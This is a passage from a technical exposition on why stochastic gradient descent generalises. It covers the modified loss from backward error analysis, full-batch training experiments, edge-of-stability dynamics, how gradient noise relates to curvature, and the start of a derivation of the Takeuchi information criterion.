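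1. **One epoch.** By the time SGD reaches batch j, earlier batches have already moved θ by −η times the sum of their gradients. The gradient of batch j is therefore about g_j − ηH_j·(sum of earlier g_k). After all m steps, θ is about θ₀ − η·Σg_k + η²·(sum of H_j g_k over all pairs in which k came before j). The middle term is −mη∇L for any order of the batches.
2. **Average over orders.** In a random order, k comes before j half the time. The average of the last term is half the sum over all pairs with j ≠ k, which equals ½η²(m²H∇L − ΣH_k g_k).
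3. **Compare with gradient flow.** Flow on L for the same time, mη, reaches θ₀ − mη∇L + ½m²η²H∇L. It already contains every term except −½η²ΣH_k g_k, which equals −¼η² times the gradient of Σ‖g_k‖².
4. **Turn the remainder into a loss.** Spreading this remainder over the time mη gives an extra velocity of −(η/4m) times the gradient of Σ‖g_k‖².

On average over an epoch, SGD therefore follows gradient flow on

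L + (η/4m)·Σ‖∇L_k‖²,

where the sum runs over the m batches.

The mean squared batch gradient is the squared full gradient plus the mean squared deviation from it, so the penalty has two parts. The full-gradient part, (η/4)‖∇L‖², is the same as in full-batch training. The noise part is (η/4m)·Σ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖². Averaged over random ways of splitting the data into batches, the noise part is about (η/4B)·tr(C) when the batch is much smaller than the training set, where tr(C), the trace of C, is the total variance of the per-example gradients. The temperature η/B therefore sets the strength of the penalty on gradient noise. When the noise part is much larger than the full-gradient part, runs with the same η/B have the same penalty, which gives the linear scaling rule again. With very large batches, the full-gradient part is larger and the rule fails.

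The penalty can reverse a comparison of training losses. Suppose point P has a training loss of 0.10 and batch gradients of +1 and −1, while point Q has a training loss of 0.05 and batch gradients of +3 and −3. The full gradient is zero at both points, so full-batch gradient descent would stay at either. With η = 0.1 and m = 2, η/(4m) is 0.0125. The modified loss is 0.10 + 0.0125 × (1 + 1) = 0.125 at P and 0.05 + 0.0125 × (9 + 9) = 0.275 at Q. Q has half the training loss of P but more than twice the modified loss. Q has the lower modified loss only if η is below 0.025.

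The approximation is easy to test by hand with two batch losses, ½θ² and 1.5(θ − 1)², whose average has its minimum at θ = 0.75. With η = 0.1, an epoch of SGD, averaged over the two possible batch orders, leaves θ unchanged at 0.770, and the modified loss has its minimum at 0.767. With η = 0.01, both values round to 0.7519.

### How much the derivation assumes

The derivation drops terms of order (mη)³, so it needs mη to be small. Smith, Dherin and colleagues call this "an extreme approximation" because an epoch usually has many batches. In their main experiment, the best learning rate at a batch size of 32 was η = 1/64. CIFAR-10 has about 1,560 batches per epoch at that size, so mη was about 24. Since mη equals N times the temperature, shrinking the batch at a fixed temperature leaves mη unchanged, but the neglected terms may matter more as the training set grows. The formula therefore gives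 the leading correction, and experiments have to show whether it works at practical learning rates.

The result also describes the average over batch orders, not a single run, but runs vary less than the SDE suggests. When every example appears once per epoch, the batch order makes no difference to first order in η, because the gradients add up to the same total. The SDE treats each batch as a fresh draw from the whole dataset, so some examples appear twice in an epoch and others not at all. *Error dynamics of mini-batch gradient descent with random reshuffling* (2024) cites a result that, on strongly convex losses with a suitable step-size schedule, the error falls like 1/k² after k epochs of reshuffled training, but only like 1/k when batches are drawn afresh.

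If a network can fit every training example, every batch gradient is zero at a perfect fit, so the penalty vanishes there and the modified loss has the same global minima as L. The reversal between P and Q cannot happen in this case, but the penalty can still change which minimum training reaches. Barrett and Dherin show this using a model with two parameters, a and b, one training example and loss ½(y − abx)². Every pair with ab = y/x fits the example perfectly. The modified loss is L·(1 + (η/2)(a² + b²)x²), which is zero at the same pairs but slopes differently elsewhere. With a larger learning rate, gradient descent finished at pairs with smaller a² + b², where the loss surface is flatter.

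### Adding the penalty by hand

If the penalty explains why large learning rates generalise better, adding it to the loss should give a small learning rate the same benefit. Barrett and Dherin tried this first, adding a penalty on the full gradient to the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose by more than 12%, which they present as an initial demonstration. In their other experiments, fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. They measured both when test accuracy was highest, which is not a neutral choice, though they also tried other stopping points.

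The minibatch version of the penalty is the better test because it includes the part due to gradient noise. Smith, Dherin and colleagues trained a narrow Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs at a batch size of 32, without momentum, batch normalisation or learning-rate decay. They added the penalty to the loss with a coefficient of λ/4 instead of η/4, so λ plays the role of the learning rate η. They kept the actual learning rate at 1/512, which is too low for good test accuracy without the penalty.

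The penalised runs had significantly higher test accuracy late in training. Moreover, the best λ was 1/64, which is exactly the learning rate that gave the best accuracy on the plain loss. The penalty also brought the two ways of tuning together:

- On the plain loss, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy.
- With λ = 1/64 in the loss, the same learning rate, 1/256, was best for both.

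When the learning rate is high, training loss often stops improving at a level that looks like failure to converge. Runs with a large learning rate and runs with a large penalty coefficient λ ended with similar plain training loss, which suggests that part of this plateau comes from the penalty. Someone comparing runs by training loss would then reject the run that generalises better, because the penalty that improves its generalisation also raises its training loss.

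Each figure is the mean of the best five of seven runs, taken at their highest test accuracy during training, so all are somewhat optimistic. For a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the best λ (1/4) was eight times the best η (1/32). The penalty still helped, but the exact match on CIFAR-10 seems partly due to luck.

### Temperature or step size?

In ordinary SGD, η/B sets both the temperature and the noise part of the penalty, so experiments that vary only the batch size and learning rate can't distinguish between the two accounts. Smith, Dherin and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm. In what they call n-step SGD, the optimiser takes n small steps with learning rate α on each batch. These n steps move θ about as far as one step with learning rate nα.

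To first order, n-step SGD with rate α has the same SDE as ordinary SGD with rate nα. If the temperature of the SDE governs test accuracy, changing n should make little difference once the learning rate is tuned. Backward error analysis, however, gives a penalty proportional to α, not nα. A larger n lowers the largest α at which training is stable, so the best available penalty is weaker and test accuracy should fall.

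With a larger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 400 epochs, the best test accuracy was 93.5% for n = 1 and 88.8% for n = 16, even though the n = 16 run made 16 times as many updates. Tuning the number of epochs separately for each n did not remove the difference. On Fashion-MNIST, different values of n gave about the same accuracy whenever α was the same.

This is good evidence that the SDE in its simple form does not explain the benefit of SGD at useful learning rates. The SDE may be accurate when η is tiny, but as η goes to zero at a fixed batch size, the temperature also goes to zero and SGD becomes gradient flow, so the noise that is supposed to help disappears. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, a 2025 paper on the SDE approach, describes the scaling law as intrinsic to the limit that produces the equation. It also cites earlier comparisons of SGD with finely simulated SDEs, which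 examine where the two diverge when η/B is large.

Practitioners can still use the temperature to work out how to change η when they change B, and it sets the strength of the noise part of the penalty. But the n-step experiment undermines the idea that random wandering at that temperature produces the better solution.

### Full-batch training with the penalty

If the penalty is what matters, it should be able to replace minibatch noise entirely. Geiping and colleagues made this replacement for the ResNet-18 whose main result appears in the previous section, and their ablations show how much each component contributed.

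The baseline was well-tuned SGD with a batch size of 128. Later runs used the full training set of 50,000 images as the batch and introduced one change after another. The table gives validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random image augmentation, and the plain training loss at the end of training.

| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch 128, 300 epochs | 117,000 | 95.70% | 0.0017 |
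| Full batch, 300 epochs | 300 | 75.42% | 0.521 |
| Full batch, 3,000 epochs | 3,000 | 87.36% | 0.0353 |
| … with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% | 0.0017 |
| … with the penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% | 0.0016 |
| … with the penalty over blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% | 0.0016 |
| … with reshuffling every epoch | 3,000 | 95.91% | 0.0024 |

Most of the 20-point shortfall in the second row comes from poor optimisation. The training loss is 300 times that of SGD because 300 steps are far too few. The linear scaling rule gives a learning rate of 39 for a batch this large, but the loss surface is too sharply curved for that rate. Geiping and colleagues raised the rate only to 0.4, over a 400-step warm-up, and the loss still sometimes shot up before recovering. Clipping the full gradient to a maximum length of 0.25 at each step made training much more stable and brought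 the training loss down to the level of SGD.

At that point the two runs have the same training loss, but SGD is still 1.85 points more accurate, so a stronger optimiser would not have closed the gap. Adding the penalty from the modified loss closed it. Geiping and colleagues computed this penalty over fixed blocks of 128 images, which gives the penalty that SGD with a batch size of 128 would impose implicitly, and used exactly the theory's coefficient, η/4. The final row of the table has a higher training loss than the three rows above it, and the best accuracy.

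The ingredients depended on each other:

- With the learning rate at 0.4, the penalty alone raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70%. Doubling the rate as well gave 95.54%.
- Without the penalty, doubling the rate slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75%.
- Without clipping, the run with the penalty over blocks of 32 reached only 91.08%.
- With all the changes but only 300 steps, accuracy was 86.28%.
- Adding the penalty to SGD gave 95.81%, a difference within the noise between runs. This is what one would expect if SGD already imposes the penalty implicitly.

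Other proposed remedies for large batches, tried in place of clipping, scored below the unclipped run's 87.36%. Label smoothing gave 85.94% on average, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which explicitly seeks flat regions, gave 68.77%.

With the same settings, three other image networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121) scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher with the recipe than with SGD. VGG-16, an older design, needed a looser limit on the gradient and scored half a point lower than with SGD.

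Random augmentation also adds noise, so Geiping and colleagues removed it too. On the plain 50,000 images, the full-batch recipe reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% with a retuned learning rate. They then made ten augmented copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. On this larger set, the full-batch recipe reached 95.11% with no randomness in the gradient, and SGD reached 95.20%. Without clipping and the penalty, full-batch training reached 88.44%.

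Image classifiers of this kind can generalise well without minibatch noise, but the noise is still useful because it supplies the penalty without extra computation. The full-batch recipe made ten times as many passes over the data and needed an extra gradient calculation on each pass for the penalty, so it took roughly 20 times the computation. Minibatch noise does not guarantee good generalisation, as the networks that SGD trained on random labels show. The kind of noise also matters. Adding random noise to the full gradient gave 79.25% accuracy in one form and 61.41% in another, compared with 75.42% without it. Those runs had only 300 steps, however, so they were unlikely to match SGD whatever noise was added.

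The experiment is consistent with SGD's noise affecting which solution it finds, because Geiping and colleagues had to add that effect back explicitly, with a penalty computed from the gradients of small blocks of data. They also note that the theory offers no guarantee at their learning rates, so the penalty worked outside the range for which anyone had derived it.

### When the learning rate is close to the stability limit

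Both accounts assume that the learning rate η is small relative to curvature, but networks often train at the limit of stability. In full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of H tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there while the loss keeps falling over time, a regime known as the edge of stability. Backward error analysis relies on an expansion in powers of η, which no longer converges near this limit. Smith, Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether oscillations at large learning rates contribute to generalisation.

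For minibatch SGD, the limit applies to batch sharpness, which is the curvature of a batch's own loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024, heavily revised in 2025) reports experiments on small image datasets in which batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size. The largest eigenvalue of the full H settled below that level, and was lower for smaller batches.

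Andreyev and Beneventano also separate two reasons why SGD oscillates. At a fixed learning rate η, it always jitters around a minimum, even a flat one, because different batches give different gradients. It can also overshoot because the curvature is too high for its step size. Raising η or reducing the batch size B makes the jitter grow a little and settle again, but makes the loss surge if SGD is overshooting. Adding random noise to full-batch gradient descent reproduces the jitter but not the way curvature changes from batch to batch. Andreyev and Beneventano conclude that studying noisy gradient descent or SDEs can be misleading about SGD. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) gives a small example in which SGD moved towards the solution with the smallest parameters, whether or not it reused examples within an epoch, but gradient descent with added noise did not.

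The size and even the sign of the penalty depend on the optimiser. For full-batch gradient descent with momentum, the formula given by Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, makes the penalty 19 times as strong at β = 0.9 as for plain gradient descent with the same effective learning rate. For Adam they derive a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, with the coefficient

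(η/2)·[(1 + β)/(1 − β) − (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)],

where ρ controls Adam's running average of squared gradients. At the usual values, β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980. The term is negative, so for most of training it works against small gradients. Late in training, when gradients are tiny, it turns into an ordinary penalty. In their full-batch experiments with several kinds of image network, the settings with a stronger negative term generalised worse. This analysis leaves out minibatch noise, so it doesn't settle how Adam behaves in normal use.

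Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, try to keep both the noise and the finite step size. They follow a large group of runs that start from the same point and see different batches, and derive equations for the average position of the runs and for their spread, a covariance matrix Σ. The average run goes downhill on

L + ½·tr(ΣH).

With one parameter, the loss that SGD effectively minimises is the loss averaged over the spread of the runs. A group of runs spread across a narrow valley has a higher average loss than a group spread equally far across a wide one.

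In full-batch training, the spread along a direction of curvature h changes at the rate h(ηh − 2), so it shrinks when 0 < h < 2/η and grows when h > 2/η. For η = 0.1 the threshold is h = 20, and the rate is −10 at h = 10 and +30 at h = 30. An SDE has only the −2h part of the rate, so its spread shrinks at any positive curvature, and it lacks the instability that lets a run leave a sharp minimum. Barrett and Dherin stress that their penalty cannot make a run leave one, since a local minimum of L is still a local minimum of their modified loss.

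Schmid and Murray tested the equations on very small networks. For a linear network with eight parameters, the equations predicted SGD's learning curves much better than gradient flow did at large η and small B. For a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they predicted the total spread to within 10% at low and moderate noise. The predictions failed at the smallest batch sizes, where a few runs strayed far from the rest and the distribution no longer resembled a bell curve.

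In a valley with constant curvature and a small η, Schmid and Murray's extra term, ½·tr(ΣH), equals the noise part of the modified loss, (η/4B)·tr(C), once the spread stops changing. At that point ΣH + HΣ = (η/B)C, and taking the trace of both sides gives the equality. But Schmid and Murray hold Σ fixed while the average run moves, so their term pushes θ towards lower curvature, while the term in the modified loss pushes it towards less gradient noise. Whether these lead to the same solutions depends on how C and H are related.

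## How noise and curvature together select among minima

In trained networks, gradient noise (C) and curvature (H) mostly rise and fall together, but the relation is loose enough that SGD can end at a flatter or sharper solution, depending on the data.

### H, F and C side by side

The Hessian H and the gradient covariance C use the real labels, while the Fisher matrix F uses labels drawn from the model's own predictions. When the loss is −log p, F also equals the average second derivative of the loss under those labels. Thomas and colleagues stress that H and F describe curvature and C describes noise, although many papers call C the "empirical Fisher" and use it in place of F.

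If the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data exactly, all three matrices are equal. H and F are also equal whenever the second derivative does not depend on the label, as in logistic regression. The table shows one-parameter cases. The first two rows are the averaging problems from the opening section, at their minimum. In the last two, a model whose parameter is the log-odds estimates how often a coin lands heads. The true rate is 90%.

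| Case | H | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Average of −8, 2 and 12 | 1 | 1 | 66.7 |
| Coin, model predicts 50% heads | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Coin, model predicts 90% heads | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Squared loss corresponds to a model in which the data scatter around θ with a variance of 1, so F is 1 however much the data actually scatter. C depends on the actual scatter, and more data would not bring it closer to F. In the coin example, C matches the other two once the model's prediction is right.

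In a neural network, H and F differ by a term that multiplies the prediction errors by the curvature of the network's outputs. With squared loss, this term is zero when the network fits every example perfectly. C is also zero, because each example's gradient is zero, but H and F stay positive.

### How closely they align in trained networks

Thomas and colleagues measured all three matrices every 75,000 steps over 750,000 steps of training. They trained logistic regression, two fully connected networks and two small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They shrank the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly. They compared the matrices using the ratio of their traces, which measures scale, and the cosine between them, which is 1 if they are proportional.

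At the start of training, H was not aligned with C or F, but the cosine similarity between each pair of matrices soon became very high, much higher than for two random low-rank matrices. F and H were also close in scale, while C was larger than both. A low training loss did not guarantee that C and F were close. Thomas and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between them that depends on the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data, and a single badly mispredicted example can make that mismatch large.

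A high cosine between H and C is weaker evidence that they are proportional than it seems, because the steepest directions dominate it. Suppose H has curvatures of 100 and 1 in two directions, and C has variances of 1,000 and 1. The ratio of noise variance to curvature is then 10 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one, but the cosine is 0.99996.

How noise is distributed across directions can matter even when its total amount is fixed. In a 20-parameter quadratic problem, Thomas and colleagues compared noise concentrated in the steep directions with noise concentrated in the flat ones. SGD took 2,090 steps to get within 0.01 of the minimum loss with noise in the steep directions and 1,731 with noise in the flat ones. Newton's method took 29 and 2,663 steps respectively, because it divides each step by the curvature, which amplifies noise in the flat directions.

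### Why C is not simply proportional to H

The usual argument that C is proportional to H is that the model's probabilities should match the data near the end of training, which should make both C and H close to F. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) object that each training example has one fixed label, so matching the data would mean giving that label a probability of exactly 1. A classifier trained with cross-entropy can only do that with infinitely large weights.

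They also point out that C and H have different units. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies H by ten but C by a hundred, because C is quadratic in the gradient. Any constant linking the two must therefore depend on the scale of the loss.

With squared loss and a single output, a natural candidate for this constant is 2L. The gradient for one example is its prediction error times the slope of the network's output. If the errors are unrelated to the slopes, C is about the mean squared error times F, which is 2L·F. Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, say that this formula is not accurate for the whole matrix. They proved weaker versions that hold regardless of the number of parameters, for linear models and, when noise is measured by its effect on the loss, for two-layer networks. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, the noise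 in each direction was roughly proportional to the curvature. In the larger ResNet-38 and VGG-13 networks, noise still tended to be larger where curvature was larger, but the relation was much looser.

Some recent theories assume that gradient noise aligns with curvature. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, set the noise covariance C equal to H. They justify this with a regression problem in which C is comparable to H times the sum of the label noise and the remaining error. This is reasonable for their problem, where label noise dominates and there is only one output.

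### Noise as the average squared curvature

Zhang, Yang and Tu derive a relation that does not depend on the choice of loss. It covers one fully connected layer, which multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W:

1. **Pair up examples.** Take two random batches and match each example in one with an example of the same class in the other, choosing pairs whose inputs to the layer are as similar as possible.
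2. **Turn a change of input into a change of weights.** Replacing a with a + Δa changes the layer's output by WΔa. Keeping a and changing the weights by ΔW has the same effect if ΔW·a = WΔa. The smallest such change is (WΔa)aᵀ/‖a‖².
3. **Use the curvature.** The second example's loss is therefore the first example's loss at slightly different weights. Its gradient differs by about h·ΔW, where h is the Hessian of that one example's loss.
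4. **Average.** C is the covariance of these gradient differences, up to a constant. If the weight changes are spread evenly over all directions, C is proportional to the average of h².

H is the average of the per-example curvatures h, and C is proportional to the average of h². C can grow like H² or like H, depending on how the per-example curvatures differ between directions. Suppose the examples have curvatures of 10 and 30 in a steep direction and 1 and 3 in a flat one. The mean is ten times as large in the steep direction and the mean square is a hundred times as large, so C grows like H². Now suppose that every example has a curvature of 10 in the steep direction, while in the flat one a tenth of the examples have a curvature of 10 and the rest have none. The mean and the mean square are both ten times as large in the steep direction, so C grows like H.

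Zhang, Yang and Tu prove that these are the extremes, provided no example has negative curvature. The average squared curvature is then at least the square of the average curvature, and at most the largest curvature times the average. So if the diagonal entries follow a power law, C_ii ∝ H_ii^γ, then γ lies between 1 and 2.

They tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three, six or ten classes, using small fully connected and convolutional networks without batch normalisation. In each network they analysed one hidden fully connected layer with about 2,500 weights. The table gives the range of measured exponents across the three class counts.

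| Network and data | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

With squared loss the exponent is close to 1, so noise variance is nearly proportional to curvature. The two values just below 1 are not a serious problem, since the derivation is approximate and each fit covers a limited range of curvatures. With cross-entropy the exponent is always above 1, and the formula predicted it to within 0.05 for each network. At an exponent of 1.5, a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance.

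Each example's Hessian has one dominant eigenvalue. The losses seem to differ because, with cross-entropy, the examples with the largest dominant eigenvalues also tend to line up with the steepest directions of H. When Zhang, Yang and Tu replaced the dominant eigenvalues with their mean, the cross-entropy exponent fell towards 1, while the results for squared loss hardly changed. It is still not known why cross-entropy produces this correlation.

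In a network with four hidden layers, the exponent was smaller in layers closer to the output, and the layers together need not follow a single power law. Zhang, Yang and Tu expect similar relations in transformers but did not test any.

### Which minima SGD can stay at

Per-example curvature also determines which minima are stable under SGD. Suppose the network has one parameter and fits every example, so all the per-example losses have their minimum at the same point. Let the loss on example i be ½aᵢd², where d is the distance from that minimum, and let the aᵢ have mean h and standard deviation s.

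An SGD step multiplies d by 1 − ηa, where a is the average curvature of the examples in the batch. If SGD draws the batch with replacement, a has mean h and variance s²/B. The mean square of a random number is its squared mean plus its variance, so each step multiplies the expected value of d² by

(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B.

The minimum is stable if this is at most 1. Wu, Ma and E (2018) derived the condition for a batch size of 1 in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, then extended it to larger batches and many parameters. They assume batches are drawn without replacement, so 1/B becomes (N − B)/(B(N − 1)). The two factors are nearly equal when the batch is a small part of the training set.

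If a fifth of the examples have a curvature of 50 and the rest have none, then h = 10 and s = 20. With η = 0.1, full-batch gradient descent multiplies d by 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0 and reaches the minimum in one step. SGD multiplies the expected squared distance by 0 + 0.01 × 400/B = 4/B at each step. This factor is 1 at B = 4, so SGD converges with larger batches and leaves the minimum with smaller ones. With B = 16 the factor is 0.25, and with B = 1 the expected squared distance quadruples at every step.

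With B = 1, a flat example leaves d unchanged and a steep one multiplies it by 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4, so d never gets closer to zero. This is consistent with the batch sharpness from the previous section, which is 50 at B = 1, above the limit 2/η = 20, and about 14 at B = 16, below the limit.

For models with many parameters, Wu and colleagues reduce their condition to two requirements. Sharpness must be at most 2/η, and non-uniformity, the spread of per-example curvature, must be at most about √B/η, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Raising the learning rate tightens both limits, while reducing the batch size tightens only the limit on non-uniformity.

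Two losses that share minima at 0 and 1 illustrate the effect. At 0, both losses have a curvature of 2. At 1, their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average to 2. Full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.7 stays at either minimum. SGD with a batch size of 1 stays at 0, but when it starts next to 1 it always leaves and ends up at 0. The two minima are equally sharp, so flatness cannot explain why SGD ends up at 0.

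Wu and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images with squared loss. They avoided cross-entropy because its curvature vanishes as the loss approaches zero, which makes the quadratic approximation fail. On CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, full-batch solutions had a non-uniformity of about 350, while SGD solutions with B = 4 had about 100, below the stability limit of 200 for that batch size. Smaller batches also led to lower sharpness, which the stability condition does not require. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sharpness and non-uniformity being strongly correlated in all their networks, so that lowering one lowers the other.

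The condition also predicted when SGD would leave a solution. Full-batch training at η = 0.1 on clothing images, some with random labels, found a minimum with a non-uniformity of 51.7. At the same learning rate, the condition limits non-uniformity to 10 for SGD with B = 1, 20 with B = 4 and about 100 with B = 100. SGD left the minimum with B = 1 and B = 4 but stayed there with B = 100.

The direction SGD takes when it leaves a minimum depends on how its noise aligns with curvature. Full-batch gradient descent leaves along the steepest direction, because only directions with curvature above 2/η are unstable. In SGD, a rise in the loss increases the noise in each direction in proportion to that direction's curvature, and there are many moderately curved directions. Wang and Wu showed that SGD therefore moves a substantial distance along flatter directions, and confirmed this in VGG-19 and ResNet-110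 networks. They also built a two-parameter valley that becomes flatter along its length. When they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, SGD travelled along the valley towards flatter points, while gradient descent only bounced between the walls, even after extensive tuning. They have not shown that SGD travels along valleys in this way in real networks.

### Full-batch training and the edge of stability

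For full-batch gradient descent, the stability condition is just h ≤ 2/η, which leaves many flat minima available. Wu and colleagues found that training usually ended at about the highest sharpness the learning rate permits. The table shows the average sharpness over five runs.

| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit, 2/η | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
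| Clothing images | 53.5 | 39.3 | 19.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 198.9 | 39.8 | 19.8 | 3.6 | diverged | diverged |

This is the edge of stability from the previous section. Cohen and colleagues, who documented it in 2021, called the rise in sharpness that leads to it progressive sharpening. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, summarise an explanation by Damian and colleagues for why training doesn't diverge there:

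1. While the sharpness is below 2/η, moving downhill on the loss also raises the sharpness, at a rate α.
2. Once it exceeds 2/η, the parameters bounce from side to side along the steepest direction, and the bounces grow.
3. If the parameters bounce a distance x to either side, their average loss rises by ½x² times the sharpness. The gradient therefore gains a component that pushes towards lower sharpness, with a strength that grows with x².
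4. The sharpness falls back below 2/η, the bounces shrink and sharpening resumes.

Gradient descent therefore behaves roughly as if it were minimising the loss subject to a cap of 2/η on the sharpness.

Liao and colleagues add gradient noise to this account. Noise keeps the parameters bouncing even when the sharpness is below 2/η, so the push towards lower sharpness already acts there and the sharpness settles below 2/η. They put the gap at ηβσ²/(4α), where β is the strength of the push and σ² is the variance of the batch noise in the steepest direction. With η = 0.1, σ² = 0.4 and 2α/β = 0.01, the sharpness settles at 18 instead of 20. Doubling the batch size halves σ² and raises the sharpness to 19. This explains why Andreyev and Beneventano found that smaller batches give lower full-batch sharpness. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed quantitatively with measurements on several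 kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

Training does not always reach the edge of stability. At η = 0.01, the clothing-image network finished with a sharpness of 53.5, far below the limit of 200. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), sharpness increases more with more training data, deeper networks and larger batches, and less with a higher SGD learning rate. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the learning rate allows it to increase.

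### When SGD moves towards sharper solutions

These results limit sharpness but don't show that SGD moves towards flat solutions below that limit. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, studied an exactly solvable model with no built-in preference for flatness. It is a multilayer linear network that learns a linear function with several outputs from noisy labels, using squared loss. Scaling up one layer and scaling down the next by the same factor changes the sharpness but not the network's outputs. The model therefore has infinitely many equally good minima, some arbitrarily sharp.

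Because the labels are noisy, the individual gradients are not zero at these minima. To leading order in η, SGD minimises the modified loss, so among minima with equal loss it favours the one with the smallest gradient noise, tr(C). The sharpness, tr(H), adds up how sensitive each output is to the weights. tr(C) adds up the same sensitivities but weights each output by the variance of its label noise. If every output has the same label noise, the minimum with the least gradient noise is also the flattest. If the label noise is uneven, SGD can reduce tr(C) by making the noisy outputs less sensitive and the clean ones more sensitive, even if this raises the sharpness.

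The smallest version of their model has two layers, two inputs and two outputs, and learns to copy its inputs. The table compares two solutions in which the first layer multiplies the inputs by a and b, and the second layer multiplies the results by 1/a and 1/b. The balanced solution has a = b = 1, and the unbalanced one has a² = 0.14 and b² = 1.41. The noise columns give tr(C) when the label noise on both outputs has variance 1, and when the variance on the second output is raised to 100.

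| Solution | Sharpness, tr(H) | tr(C), variances 1 and 1 | tr(C), variances 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 8 | 8 | 404 |
| Unbalanced | 18.7 | 18.7 | 313 |

With even noise, SGD moves towards the balanced solution, which is the flattest. With uneven noise, it moves towards the unbalanced one, which is more than twice as sharp. In deep networks with very uneven noise across two outputs, SGD reaches a sharpness of about *r* times the lowest possible, where *r* is the ratio of the larger noise standard deviation to the smaller. Earlier theory of label noise mostly covered networks with a single output, where this cannot happen.

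Full-batch gradient descent has no such drift, because the full gradient is zero at all of these minima. When Xu and colleagues switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch descent partway through training, the sharpening stopped. This mechanism is therefore separate from progressive sharpening, which occurs without gradient noise and leads to the edge of stability.

They also trained fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks on regression and classification tasks, and the final sharpness increased as the label noise became more uneven. The regression results are more convincing because cross-entropy makes it harder to separate the effect of SGD from that of the task. With cross-entropy, label noise changes the predicted probabilities and so the curvature directly, as in the coin example. Xu and colleagues suggest that uneven noise might explain sharpening in language models,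 since words like "the" are easier to predict than nouns and verbs, but they do not test this on a language model trained on real text.

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, using a measure of sharpness relative to F. Their proof assumes that the noise covariance is proportional to F. This assumption fails in Xu and colleagues' model exactly when the label noise is uneven, so the two results don't contradict each other.

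### What decides between flatter and sharper solutions

If the network fits every training example, C is zero at every minimum, and nothing pushes a run that has reached one towards flatter or sharper minima nearby. The learning rate and batch size then act through the stability condition, which excludes minima whose curvature is too high or varies too much across examples. Which of the remaining minima a run reaches depends on its starting point and path.

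If errors remain because the labels are noisy or the data are too varied to memorise, gradient noise persists at the minimum, and SGD drifts towards solutions with less noise. These solutions are flatter when the errors are spread evenly across the outputs, but can be sharper when they are not.

The learning rate affects both cases. Xu and colleagues' theory holds for small learning rates, where the stability limit is far away. At a larger rate, a sharper solution may be unstable no matter how little gradient noise it has, so the drift towards sharper solutions should stop at that limit. Xu and colleagues think the sharpening may weaken considerably at very large learning rates, but their theory does not cover those rates.

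A rise or fall in sharpness during one run is poor evidence of what SGD favours. In the linear model, the final sharpness does not depend on the starting point, so the same algorithm on the same data can make one run sharper and another flatter, depending on how sharp each was at the start. Comparing SGD with full-batch descent from the same minimum is more informative because it removes the effect of the starting point.

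## Estimating the gap between training and test loss from noise and curvature

Gradient noise and curvature affect which solution SGD reaches. Together they also give an estimate of how far the test loss at that solution will exceed the training loss. The statistician Kei Takeuchi published this estimate in 1976, and its usual name is the Takeuchi information criterion:

gap ≈ Tr(H⁻¹C)/N.

H and C are averages over the full data distribution, not only the training set. With a single parameter, the formula is C/(HN), the noise divided by the curvature and by the number of training examples.

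### Deriving the criterion

Imagine an unlimited supply of test data, and let θ* be the parameter value with the lowest average loss on it. The training set is a random sample of N examples, so the training loss has its minimum somewhere else. With one parameter, the derivation has five steps:

1. **Slope at θ\*.** The test loss is flat at θ*. The training loss averages only N examples, so it has a small slope g there. Across random training sets, g has mean zero and variance C/N.
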